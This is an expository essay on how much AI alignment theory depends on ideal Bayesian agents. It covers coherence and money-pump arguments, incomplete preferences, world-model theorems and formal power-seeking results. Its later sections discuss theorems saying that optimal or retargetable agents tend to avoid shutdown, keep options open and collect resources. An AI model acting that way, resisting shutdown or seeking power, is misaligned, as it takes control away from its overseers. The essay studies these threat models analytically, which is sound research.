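# How much alignment theory depends on Bayesian idealizations of agents

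## What is an ideal Bayesian agent?

An ideal Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner and decision maker. It gives an exact probability to every possibility it can consider, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule when it learns something, knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs without having to work them out, and always takes the option whose outcomes it values most on average. No person or machine is like this. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed the model as an account of rational belief and choice, and researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, adopted it. According to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), studies of superintelligence have typically pictured a rational agent directed by a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision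 makers.

Much of alignment theory consists of using this model to work out whether a very capable AI would seek power, whether it would let people switch it off, and what anyone could prove about its safety in advance. Real AI systems run on finite hardware and come out of messy training processes, so it matters which answers depend on the idealization and which would hold without it. Finding out requires examining the idealization's assumptions separately.

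### A coin, a toss and a bet

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of states, actions and outcomes. States are the ways the world might be. In the best-known version of this framework, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, states are features of the world that the agent cannot control (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). An action leads to some outcome in each state, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how desirable the agent finds it.

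Suppose an agent faces a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. Those two hypotheses make up its hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds it can give any probability to. Before seeing any evidence, it gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and these probabilities are its prior. The probability of heads on the first toss is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Somebody offers a bet on that toss: win £1 on heads, lose £4 on tails. For sums this small, let utility equal money. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of its utilities over the states *s*, with the agent's probabilities as weights:

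EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here that gives 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 4 = −0.25. Declining is worth zero, so the agent declines.

When the coin lands heads, the agent conditionalizes, which means it replaces the probability of each possibility with its probability given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Before the toss, "double-headed, lands heads" had probability 1/2, "fair, lands heads" had 1/4 and "fair, lands tails" had 1/4. Heads rules out the last of these, so the other two grow to 2/3 and 1/3. The probability of heads on the next toss rises to 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and the same bet is now worth 5/6 − 4/6, or about 17p, so the agent takes it.

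The agents in alignment theory are more complex than this but work the same way. Each of their hypotheses is a whole environment, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defines as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's latest action and gives probabilities for the next observation. The agents choose a policy, a rule for acting after any history, instead of a single bet. The Bayes-optimal policy does best on average over the environments in the prior. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, is the most extreme design of this kind because its prior covers every computable environment.

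A learner's regret is how much less reward it gets than a stated benchmark policy, usually the best policy for someone who knew the true environment from the start. The agent that turned down the first bet has a regret of £1 if the coin is double-headed and zero if it is fair. Its Bayesian regret is the average of these over the prior, which is 50p.

### Six assumptions

The coin agent's arithmetic looks innocent, but it uses six separate assumptions.

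The agent has *complete preferences that fit expected utility*. It can rank any two options, and it ranks them as if it had computed their expected utilities. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries have this form exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires a ranking of every pair. Transitivity requires that anyone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Independence means that mixing the same chance of some third thing into two options does not change their order. Completeness is easy to doubt, because someone who has no view on how two options compare has not obviously made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks, for example,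 whether an agent should really be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

An ideal Bayesian agent also has *a precise prior*, one real number for each hypothesis. The coin example did not require a prior of one half. An agent that started with only 1/10 on the double-headed coin would put the probability of another heads at 13/22, or about 59%, after seeing the same result. It would refuse the bet because it would expect to lose about £1.05. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want probability spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise. An agent whose opinion is only "somewhere between a tenth and a half" has no single expected utility to maximize, so it needs some other rule.

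With *certain conditionalization*, the agent knows exactly what it has learned, is sure of it, and never forgets it. The coin agent could condition on heads because it saw the coin in good light. If a glimpse had left it only 80% sure of heads, it could not simply have conditioned on that outcome. It can also be hard to identify the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the example of a writer who works so long that she loses track of whether it is Wednesday evening or early Thursday. She thinks, "Now I still have two more sections to go." She can't tell which proposition she has just learned, because that depends on when "now" is.

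*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class and that the prior gives it positive probability. Theorists also say that such a prior has a grain of truth. Suppose the coin is in fact bent and lands heads 90% of the time. Neither of the agent's hypotheses is true, so the agent is misspecified. When the coin eventually lands tails, the agent correctly applies Bayes' rule, becomes certain that the coin is fair, and stays certain through any later run of heads. It will refuse the £1-against-£4 bet forever, although the bet is worth 50p on average each time, and its regret will grow without limit.

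*Logical omniscience* is certainty of every logical and mathematical truth and of every consequence of one's beliefs. It follows from the rules of probability without being assumed separately. A logical truth holds in all possibilities, and the probabilities of all possibilities sum to 1, so the agent must give it probability 1. Such an agent never discovers anything by thinking. Einstein did in 1915, when he worked out that general relativity entails the odd drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He had no new data, but the derivation rightly made him more confident in the theory. Some Bayesians weaken the requirement so that an agent may have no opinion about a logical truth, but must give it probability 1 if it has one. Einstein could then have had no opinion before he did the calculation, but he could not have been 60% sure that the theory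 entailed the drift.

The remaining assumption is that *the agent is separate from its environment*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the best input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. That world is larger than she is, may contain copies of her, and includes her own choices. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take some action, that action has probability zero. The probability of any outcome given that action is then 0/0, so the action's expected utility is undefined.

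The six idealizations are more independent in theory than in a real machine. Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate model of it, so when she loses the separation, she tends to lose realizability too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a number of theoretical guarantees fail without realizability. But an agent can also lose realizability while remaining completely separate from its environment, as in the bent coin example.

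### Four jobs for one idealization

The objection that no real system is an ideal Bayesian agent is serious for some uses of the idealization and irrelevant to others, depending on what it is used for.

Sometimes the idealization is a premise about what AI will be like. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that sophisticated AI systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility, because an agent that does not maximize expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss, and sophisticated systems will probably not be open to such exploitation. This argument does not require the system to contain an explicit utility function. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, similarly distinguishes explicitly from implicitly rational choice. A traveller who copies a better-informed, like-minded companion may choose just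 as well as one who calculates. The premise is still a forecast about behaviour, so evidence about how AI systems actually behave counts for or against it.

In other work the ideal agent is a limiting case, used to study a problem without the computational difficulty. The standard precedent is Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how to play perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal moves. No physical computer could complete that search, and it took another 47 years for Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. The Alignment Forum's entry on *unbounded analysis* defends the method on the ground that someone who cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing power is still confused about what the problem is. It also acknowledges that results may not carry over to realistic systems, and that mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed because nobody can run the code. The off-switch game, a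 small model of a robot deciding whether to let a human turn it off, is a simplified setting with a similar purpose.

Engineers can also use the ideal agent as a design target to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, suggest that people who understand ideal Bayesian inference could set a highly intelligent system to work on better and better approximations of it. Without probability theory, they could only ask for "good ways" to revise one's confidence, and could hardly check the answer. Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, proposed research toward a related goal, quantitative safety guarantees based on Bayesian posteriors (the probabilities that result from updating). The ideal can serve as a target even though it is out of reach. The important questions are how close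 a buildable system can get and whether a close approximation is nearly as safe, which is far from obvious.

Finally, the ideal Bayesian agent serves as a standard of rationality. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes this normative use from the interpretive use, which infers an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices, and from the descriptive use in psychology. A classic defence of the standard is the Dutch book argument. Someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its negation should consider $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Buying both costs $105 and returns exactly $100, so the buyer loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. People violate the standard all the time, but defenders reply that it describes how things ought to be, just as one can say there ought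 to be no war without supposing that anyone can end war immediately.

A proof that it would be irrational to violate some axiom does not show that a machine will obey it. Bales makes this point about the literature on exploitation, most of which is about irrationality, while the question about AI is how it will behave.

### When a conclusion depends on an assumption

Another coin example shows how a conclusion can be affected when one of its assumptions no longer holds. A predictor watches an endless series of tosses. It assumes that the tosses are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias towards heads, and its prior is uniform over all possible biases. Conditionalization then gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). The conclusion to test is that these predictions approach the coin's true rate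 of heads.

The conclusion can also be proved without the even prior. The law of large numbers implies that the share of heads in independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias converges to that bias, so someone with no prior can estimate the bias by keeping a tally, and that estimate will converge too.

The realizability assumption is harder to drop. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes two sequences of coin flips that no fixed bias would produce. In one, heads and tails strictly alternate. The convergence proof no longer applies, but its conclusion mostly still holds, because the predictions settle at one half. That is the correct long-run rate and the best approximation in the hypothesis class, though it misses the alternation completely.

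In the other sequence the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 tosses the predictor has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3. After the next 32 tosses, all tails, it favours tails by about two to one, but the next 64 tosses are heads. The conclusion is false for this sequence because the predictions never settle and there is no long-run rate for them to approach.

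If an assumption is unrealistic, a proof that relies on it no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Refuting it takes a case like the doubling runs, where the assumption and the conclusion both fail. To defend it, someone would need a different proof or evidence that such cases don't come up. Bales treats the exploitation argument this way. The argument fails as it stands because nobody has shown that violating continuity exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, and Bales then asks whether a modified version could establish the same conclusion.

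## Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

Researchers who model advanced AI as an expected utility maximizer usually defend that choice with the exploitation argument that Bales examines, which they call the coherence argument:

- An agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off by its own standards.
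- A sufficiently capable agent will not let that happen.
- So a sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximized expected utility.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published versions of this argument in 2007 and 2008. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argues that an AI would have reason to follow expected utility theory regardless of whether academics like it, because agents that depart from it end up undermining their own goals.

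If the argument works, we can make predictions about machines that nobody has built yet by assuming only that they will be good at what they do. People who accept it have often concluded that such machines would gather resources and resist being switched off. These are strong conclusions to draw from four axioms about lotteries, so the premises deserve a close look.

### Pumping money out of a cycle

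The case for the exploitability premise is strongest when preferences are circular. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it starts with an apple and would pay up to 10p for any swap it likes. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and 5p, then a pear for the quince and 5p, then an apple for the pear and 5p. The agent likes each swap, but after the third it has its apple back and is 15p poorer. A hundred rounds of this, which economists call a money pump, would cost it £15.

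No utility function over fruit could describe this agent, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear than the quince, and the quince than the apple. The agent could save its money by refusing the last swap, but at that moment it is holding a pear and would rather have an apple and 5p less, so refusing would mean acting against its current preference.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) illustrates incomplete preferences with someone who is choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they are exactly indifferent, they must prefer the egg once a dollar is added to it, but if they can't compare the two, they may still have no preference. Thornley calls this inability to compare a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom forbids it.

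A trader can try to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg, and the trader offers the album for it. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and $1. The agent doesn't prefer keeping the album to having the egg and $1 less, so it may accept again. It would then have the egg it started with, but $1 less.

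Unlike the fruit agent, which wanted each swap, the egg agent only had no objection, so it may refuse. It can follow Thornley's proposed policy of never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up the egg for the album, it would then refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

This refusal never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trader's offers. Suppose the policy forbids option B because B is worse than the egg. An agent that looks ahead would have given up the egg only if another option C, available alongside B, was not worse than the egg. The agent cannot prefer B to C, because C would then be worse than B and, by transitivity, worse than the egg, which contradicts the assumption about C.

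The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms, objected in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. An agent holding the album has only two options, the album and the egg minus a dollar. Gustafsson thinks the options it had earlier give it no reason to rule out either one, because the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still available. Thornley replied, much as Bales does, that a principle about rationality does not predict what machines will do. A machine with a memory could easily be disposed to take its past offers into account, and it has a good motive to, since this saves it money.

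Thornley's reply seems right for forecasting, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality. It also matters for the other three axioms because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's money pumps for them all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Does the refusal policy always work?

An agent can also lose out by refusing trades. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, once suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers. This rule would protect the egg agent from the trader above. But suppose the trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus $1 for the album. An agent following Wentworth's rule refuses the first swap, so it never gets the dollar. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. In *Why Not Subagents?*,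 Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdrew Wentworth's earlier view and concluded that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid ending up with a result worse than another it could have had. The agent chooses between whole plans instead of single trades. It rules out any plan whose result is worse than that of another available plan, picks any of the rest, and keeps refusing the plans it ruled out if it reconsiders later. Suppose the agent has no preference between an egg and an album, even if $1 is added to or taken from the egg. If the possible results are the egg, the album and the egg plus $1, it rules out the plain egg and may aim for either of the other two. If they are the egg, the album and the egg minus $1, it rules out the egg minus $1 and still refuses it after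 taking the album.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and, when they leave it free to choose, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs cover finite decision trees of any size, including trees with chance events if the agent plans by working backwards from the end. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive. It is enough that no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference, which still rules out the fruit agent. When there is no uncertainty, an agent that doesn't look ahead can avoid forced losses by satisfying this condition, though it may still take losses that its preferences merely permit.

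Petersen removes completeness from the idealization but keeps the prior, since the agent in these proofs still has precise probabilities. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, removed completeness from a standard set of axioms and found that the agent's preferences are then represented by a convex set of expected utilities, rather than the single one that represents complete preferences.

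In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth also questioned what the incompleteness achieves. The agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, and from then on it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

Petersen replied by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it happens to choose. If the agent is offered the egg, the egg plus $1 and the album, it will take one of the last two. An observer could explain this with complete preferences by supposing that the agent is indifferent between those two. If the agent is then offered the egg plus $1, the album and the album plus $1, the observer's theory implies that it must take the album plus $1, because that is better than the album, which the agent supposedly values exactly as much as the egg plus $1. But the real agent might still take the egg plus $1, and the observer's theory would not explain that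 choice.

An agent might also meet options that it had not imagined when it made its plan. As its refusals add up, its behaviour could then drift towards complete preferences. Petersen proves that this does not happen if the new choices involve only old options. If new options appear, the drift has a permanent upper limit, and there are always some options between which the agent can choose either way.

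An agent that can plan ahead can therefore avoid sure losses without having complete preferences. Wentworth's objection still matters to anyone who cares about how the agent actually behaves in a single run, including people who hope to use preferential gaps to build an AI that won't interfere with its own off switch.

### What the theorems prove

Defenders of the coherence argument often say that theorems support it. Thornley's appendix quotes more than a dozen papers, posts and talks that make this claim, including Omohundro's. The argument depends mostly on what the best-known theorems assume.

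Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries with known probabilities fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms. Savage started from preferences over actions, without taking probabilities as given, and used a longer list of axioms that also includes completeness and transitivity. He proved that an agent that satisfies them chooses as if it had a definite probability for every state and a utility for every outcome. Neither proof involves trades, exploitation or sure losses, so what happens to an agent that violates the axioms is a separate question.

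The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closer to what the argument needs. Suppose an agent has three policies for a day that may be rainy or sunny:

| Policy | Utility in rain | Utility in sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 5 | 2 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 6 |
| Wear a heavy coat | 2 | 3 |

Neither carrying the umbrella nor leaving it at home beats the coat in both rain and sun, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, with an average of 2.5 in rain and 4 in sun. No probability of rain makes the coat the best choice either, because it beats carrying the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 1/4, and beats leaving the umbrella at home only if the chance is above 3/5.

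The theorem generalizes this match. Under suitable conditions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. This is a mathematical link between avoiding waste and acting like a Bayesian. But the theorem, like the table, starts with every outcome assigned a number on a single scale. It therefore assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and cannot be used to establish it.

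Thornley claims on this basis that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that no theorem shows that every agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. The Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

Much of the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems* was about the title. One commenter compared it to saying there are no voting impossibility theorems because someone can doubt the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley replied that the premise is false whatever people choose to call a "coherence theorem".

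The same commenter reasonably asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Others pointed out that an agent with complete preferences is the harder one to imagine. Real agents have finite computing power, and every comparison uses some of it. Filling every gap in an agent's preferences carefully could take an enormous amount of thought, and filling them carelessly could create cycles that the fruit trader could exploit. Another commenter replied that an AI might fit expected utility theory in every case that matters and break the axioms over something trivial. Technically, no utility function could then represent it, but that wouldn't reassure anyone worried about AI.

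Thornley is right about the logic, and the last reply is right that logic doesn't settle much about risk. An advanced AI could have nearly complete preferences without any theorem requiring it. Anyone who expects such preferences needs a reason based on how people will build these systems or what they will use them for.

### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

Bales grants more to the exploitability premise than Thornley does, accepting the money pump arguments for every axiom except continuity. An AI violates continuity if, for example, it regards some catastrophe as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that catastrophe, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This behavior may be strange, but the AI gets something it wants each time it pays, so there is no guaranteed loss.

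He also doubts that capable agents will always avoid exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's preferences form the same cycle as the fruit agent's, yet boards like it survive, presumably because nobody offers them the series of trades that would exploit it.

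Exploitable preferences do no harm unless an adversary knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection against the ways people actually exploit each other, such as fraud, threats and knowing more about the stock market. Making a system coherent takes effort that developers could instead put into making it better at finance, and calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable. An AI with cyclic preferences might not want a coherent successor. If it prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, a successor without the cycle must lack one of those preferences, and may pay for swaps that the AI thinks are for the worse.

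Bales concludes that developers' efforts and competition will probably push AI systems some way towards expected utility maximization, mainly in situations where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim is much weaker than the original conclusion and more believable. It also makes the question one of degree, which researchers can investigate by measuring how coherent language models are.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

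In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, criticized the coherence argument by granting its conclusion for the sake of argument and asking what anyone could predict from the fact that an advanced AI maximizes expected utility.

Shah's answer is nothing at all, unless they know something about the utility function. Take any policy, and let *h* be the history of the world so far and *a* the next action. Define

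*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function gives one point for each step on which an agent does what a particular policy would do. Over a thousand steps that policy scores 1,000, and any policy that behaves differently along the way scores less. So a robot that only twitches on the floor maximizes the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. It doesn't gather resources or defend its off switch, and nobody can exploit it by offering it things, because there is nothing it would rather have.

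The fruit agent can be defended in the same way. Perhaps it wanted a quince at noon, a pear at one o'clock and an apple at two, and 15p was a reasonable price for that sequence. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a more familiar case. A traveller pays an airline to fly to Paris, then pays it again to fly home, and ends up where they started with less money. Nobody would call this a money pump, because the traveller wanted to visit Paris.

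If agents can care about entire histories, every behaviour is coherent, so the coherence argument rules nothing out. The argument does rule out some behaviour if agents care only about the state of the world at some later time, since the fruit trader really has exploited somebody in that case. But caring about later states of the world is a large part of what people mean by calling an agent goal-directed, and the argument has now assumed it.

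Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, agreed that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but thought that Shah was attacking a claim Yudkowsky had not made. She read Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. She considered such agents worth modelling because they are the main source of danger from AI and perhaps also the most direct means of protection against it. Kosoy conceded that the model predicts little without further restrictions on the utility function. She took this as a sign that the classical theorems start from the wrong assumptions for studying goal-directed agents, and proposed looking for better assumptions.

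Other defenders of the argument appeal to facts about training. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards it earns, usually bases those rewards on results. A policy that runs in circles wastes time and money, so it earns less reward and training tends to eliminate it. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, and Shah doesn't object to reasons of this kind. He argues that they are empirical and that the theorems can't replace them.

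Grace's own reply is that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could make some behaviour much more likely. Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour also doesn't show that the agent is coherent internally. Grace describes an assistant bot that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening-only access, $52 a year more than the original offer. Some utility function rewards this exact sequence of deals. But suppose the bot is actually driven by wishes for its user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and it weighs these differently each time it compares two offers. By its own standards, the bot then has a reason to change, and its makers and users have a reason to change it.

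Grace expects such an agent to become a less wasteful version of what it already was as it removes its conflicts. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to give more than that will probably settle on a fixed rate. It is unlikely to come to care strongly about one particular sequence of trades. Since waste makes any goal harder to achieve, becoming more coherent should usually make agents more goal-directed.

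AI Impacts lists four conditions an incoherent agent must meet to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. People often fail to meet several of these conditions. As Grace admits, hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture have not made humans coherent. The pressure toward coherence also applies only to systems that have something like preferences. Grace has shown that Shah's construction does not make coherence irrelevant to forecasting, but her argument gives only the direction of the change, not its speed.

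### What competence alone implies

All of these arguments use axioms about preferences to try to show that a competent agent has a utility function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what follows directly from competence, without those axioms.

The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. It counts as competent if, for every goal of up to *n* steps, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The environment has finitely many states. The agent can see every state and reach it from any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.

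Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's choices can use them to approximate those probabilities. The method is to give the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. The agent's goal is either to press a left button and then have the door open on at most *k* of 100 pushes, or to press a right button and then have it open on more than *k*. When *k* is 20, a competent agent presses the right button, and when *k* is 95, it presses the left. An optimal agent switches at about 70. Someone who has never seen the door and can't look inside the agent can therefore estimate the door's probability by varying *k* and seeing where the agent switches.

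If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with δ at 0.1, this comes to about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and about 2 for goals of 1,001 steps. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model of their world, however they were designed and trained. This does not apply to agents that only need to get the next step right. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal at all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

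They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents could handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would have predicted.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains why this works by proving a version that requires only a low average failure rate and allows the agent to randomize its choices. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that always picks the wrong side loses two thirds of the success it could have had. If it loses an average of only 2% on such bets, it picks the wrong side at most 3% of the time, so its choices still indicate which side is more likely to win.

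*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to some partially observed worlds, but also gives a case where it fails. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody can recover those probabilities from the policy. Nayebi shows that a competent agent in a partially observed world must at least have a memory that distinguishes between histories when its bets depend on the difference.

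These theorems support the idea that capable agents have something like accurate beliefs better than the coherence argument does. As Richens and colleagues point out, Savage's theorem can be used to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that picks its actions at random. Those beliefs need not bear any relation to the world. Their own theorem recovers the real transition probabilities. But a table of transition probabilities is not a prior over possible worlds, and an agent could acquire such a table without ever conditionalizing. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

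The model can also leave out rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the same formula with 1,001 steps allows an error of about 1.5 in a thousand, so an agent could meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

The theorem implies very little about the agent's own goals, because the goals come from outside. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot told to repair a machine or find an engineer. The robot would need much the same model of the building if it were told to wreck the machine. We can't infer from its competence at both tasks what it would do without instructions, or whether it would collect tools and keys in case they were useful later.

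## Does power-seeking depend on ideal rationality?

According to a well-known argument, a maintenance robot would collect tools and keys just in case, though we may not be able to tell this from its competence. Tools and keys help with almost any job, so the robot has a reason to want them whatever its job is. The same goes for money, computing power and, above all, staying switched on. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument informally. It became known as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means.

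In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized and proved part of the argument for power-seeking. Their theorem is about perfectly rational agents, so it doesn't show whether a fallible machine would behave the same way.

### Counting reward functions

Suppose a robot in a hallway can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can settle at the desk or the window. A reward function gives each of these states a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

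Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by how much reward it could earn from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that has been shut down earns 1/2 per step on average, because it stays in one state forever. From the room, it can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, and that reward averages 2/3. The robot therefore has more power in the room than after shutdown.

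Their main result doesn't depend on how likely each reward function is. Any reward function has a set of versions, made by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Shutdown can be the single best choice in at most half of them, because swapping the rewards of shutdown and the desk in a version that favours shutdown gives one in which the robot should enter the room. Each version that favours shutdown has its own partner of this kind, so the versions that favour the room are at least as numerous, which is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem.

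Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximize long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in any finite environment where the agent could do so and settle somewhere else. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to dodge the ghosts, although most of them don't resemble the game's score.

The theorem requires rewards to attach to states, because rewards attached to whole histories could favour the robot that only twitches on the floor. Shah, who raised that objection to the coherence argument, is one of the paper's authors. The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers staying on and keeping options open, but the claim that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture. Optimality is an even stronger idealization than Bayesian learning, since an agent with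 an optimal policy acts as if it already knew how its environment works.

### Agents that don't maximize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Suppose that in a game of Pac-Man, either a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and gets a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival under four decision rules.

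| Death | Cherry | Apple | Pick the highest | Pick the lowest | Pick at random from those worth 3 or more | Pick at random from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The maximizer and the minimizer each die under two of the six assignments and survive under the other four, but they die under different assignments. The rule that accepts anything worth at least 3 favours survival under two assignments and is evenly split between survival and death under the other four.

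All four rules are retargetable from death to survival. Let *p*(death | θ) be the probability that Pac-Man dies when the settings of his decision rule are θ, and *p*(survival | θ) the probability that he lives. The rule is retargetable if there is some rearrangement φ of the settings such that, for every θ,

if *p*(death | θ) > *p*(survival | θ), then *p*(death | φθ) < *p*(survival | φθ).

For the maximizer, φ could swap the utilities of death and cherry, or those of death and apple. Together, the two swaps turn the two fatal assignments into four different safe ones. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if *n* rearrangements work in this way and their results don't overlap, at least *n* times as many versions of the settings favour survival as favour death, and here *n* is 2.

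The settings don't have to be utilities. A dial with six positions, only one of which makes Pac-Man choose death, is also retargetable. Among rules that use utilities, the result covers any whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, including maximizers that make random errors and quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of their options.

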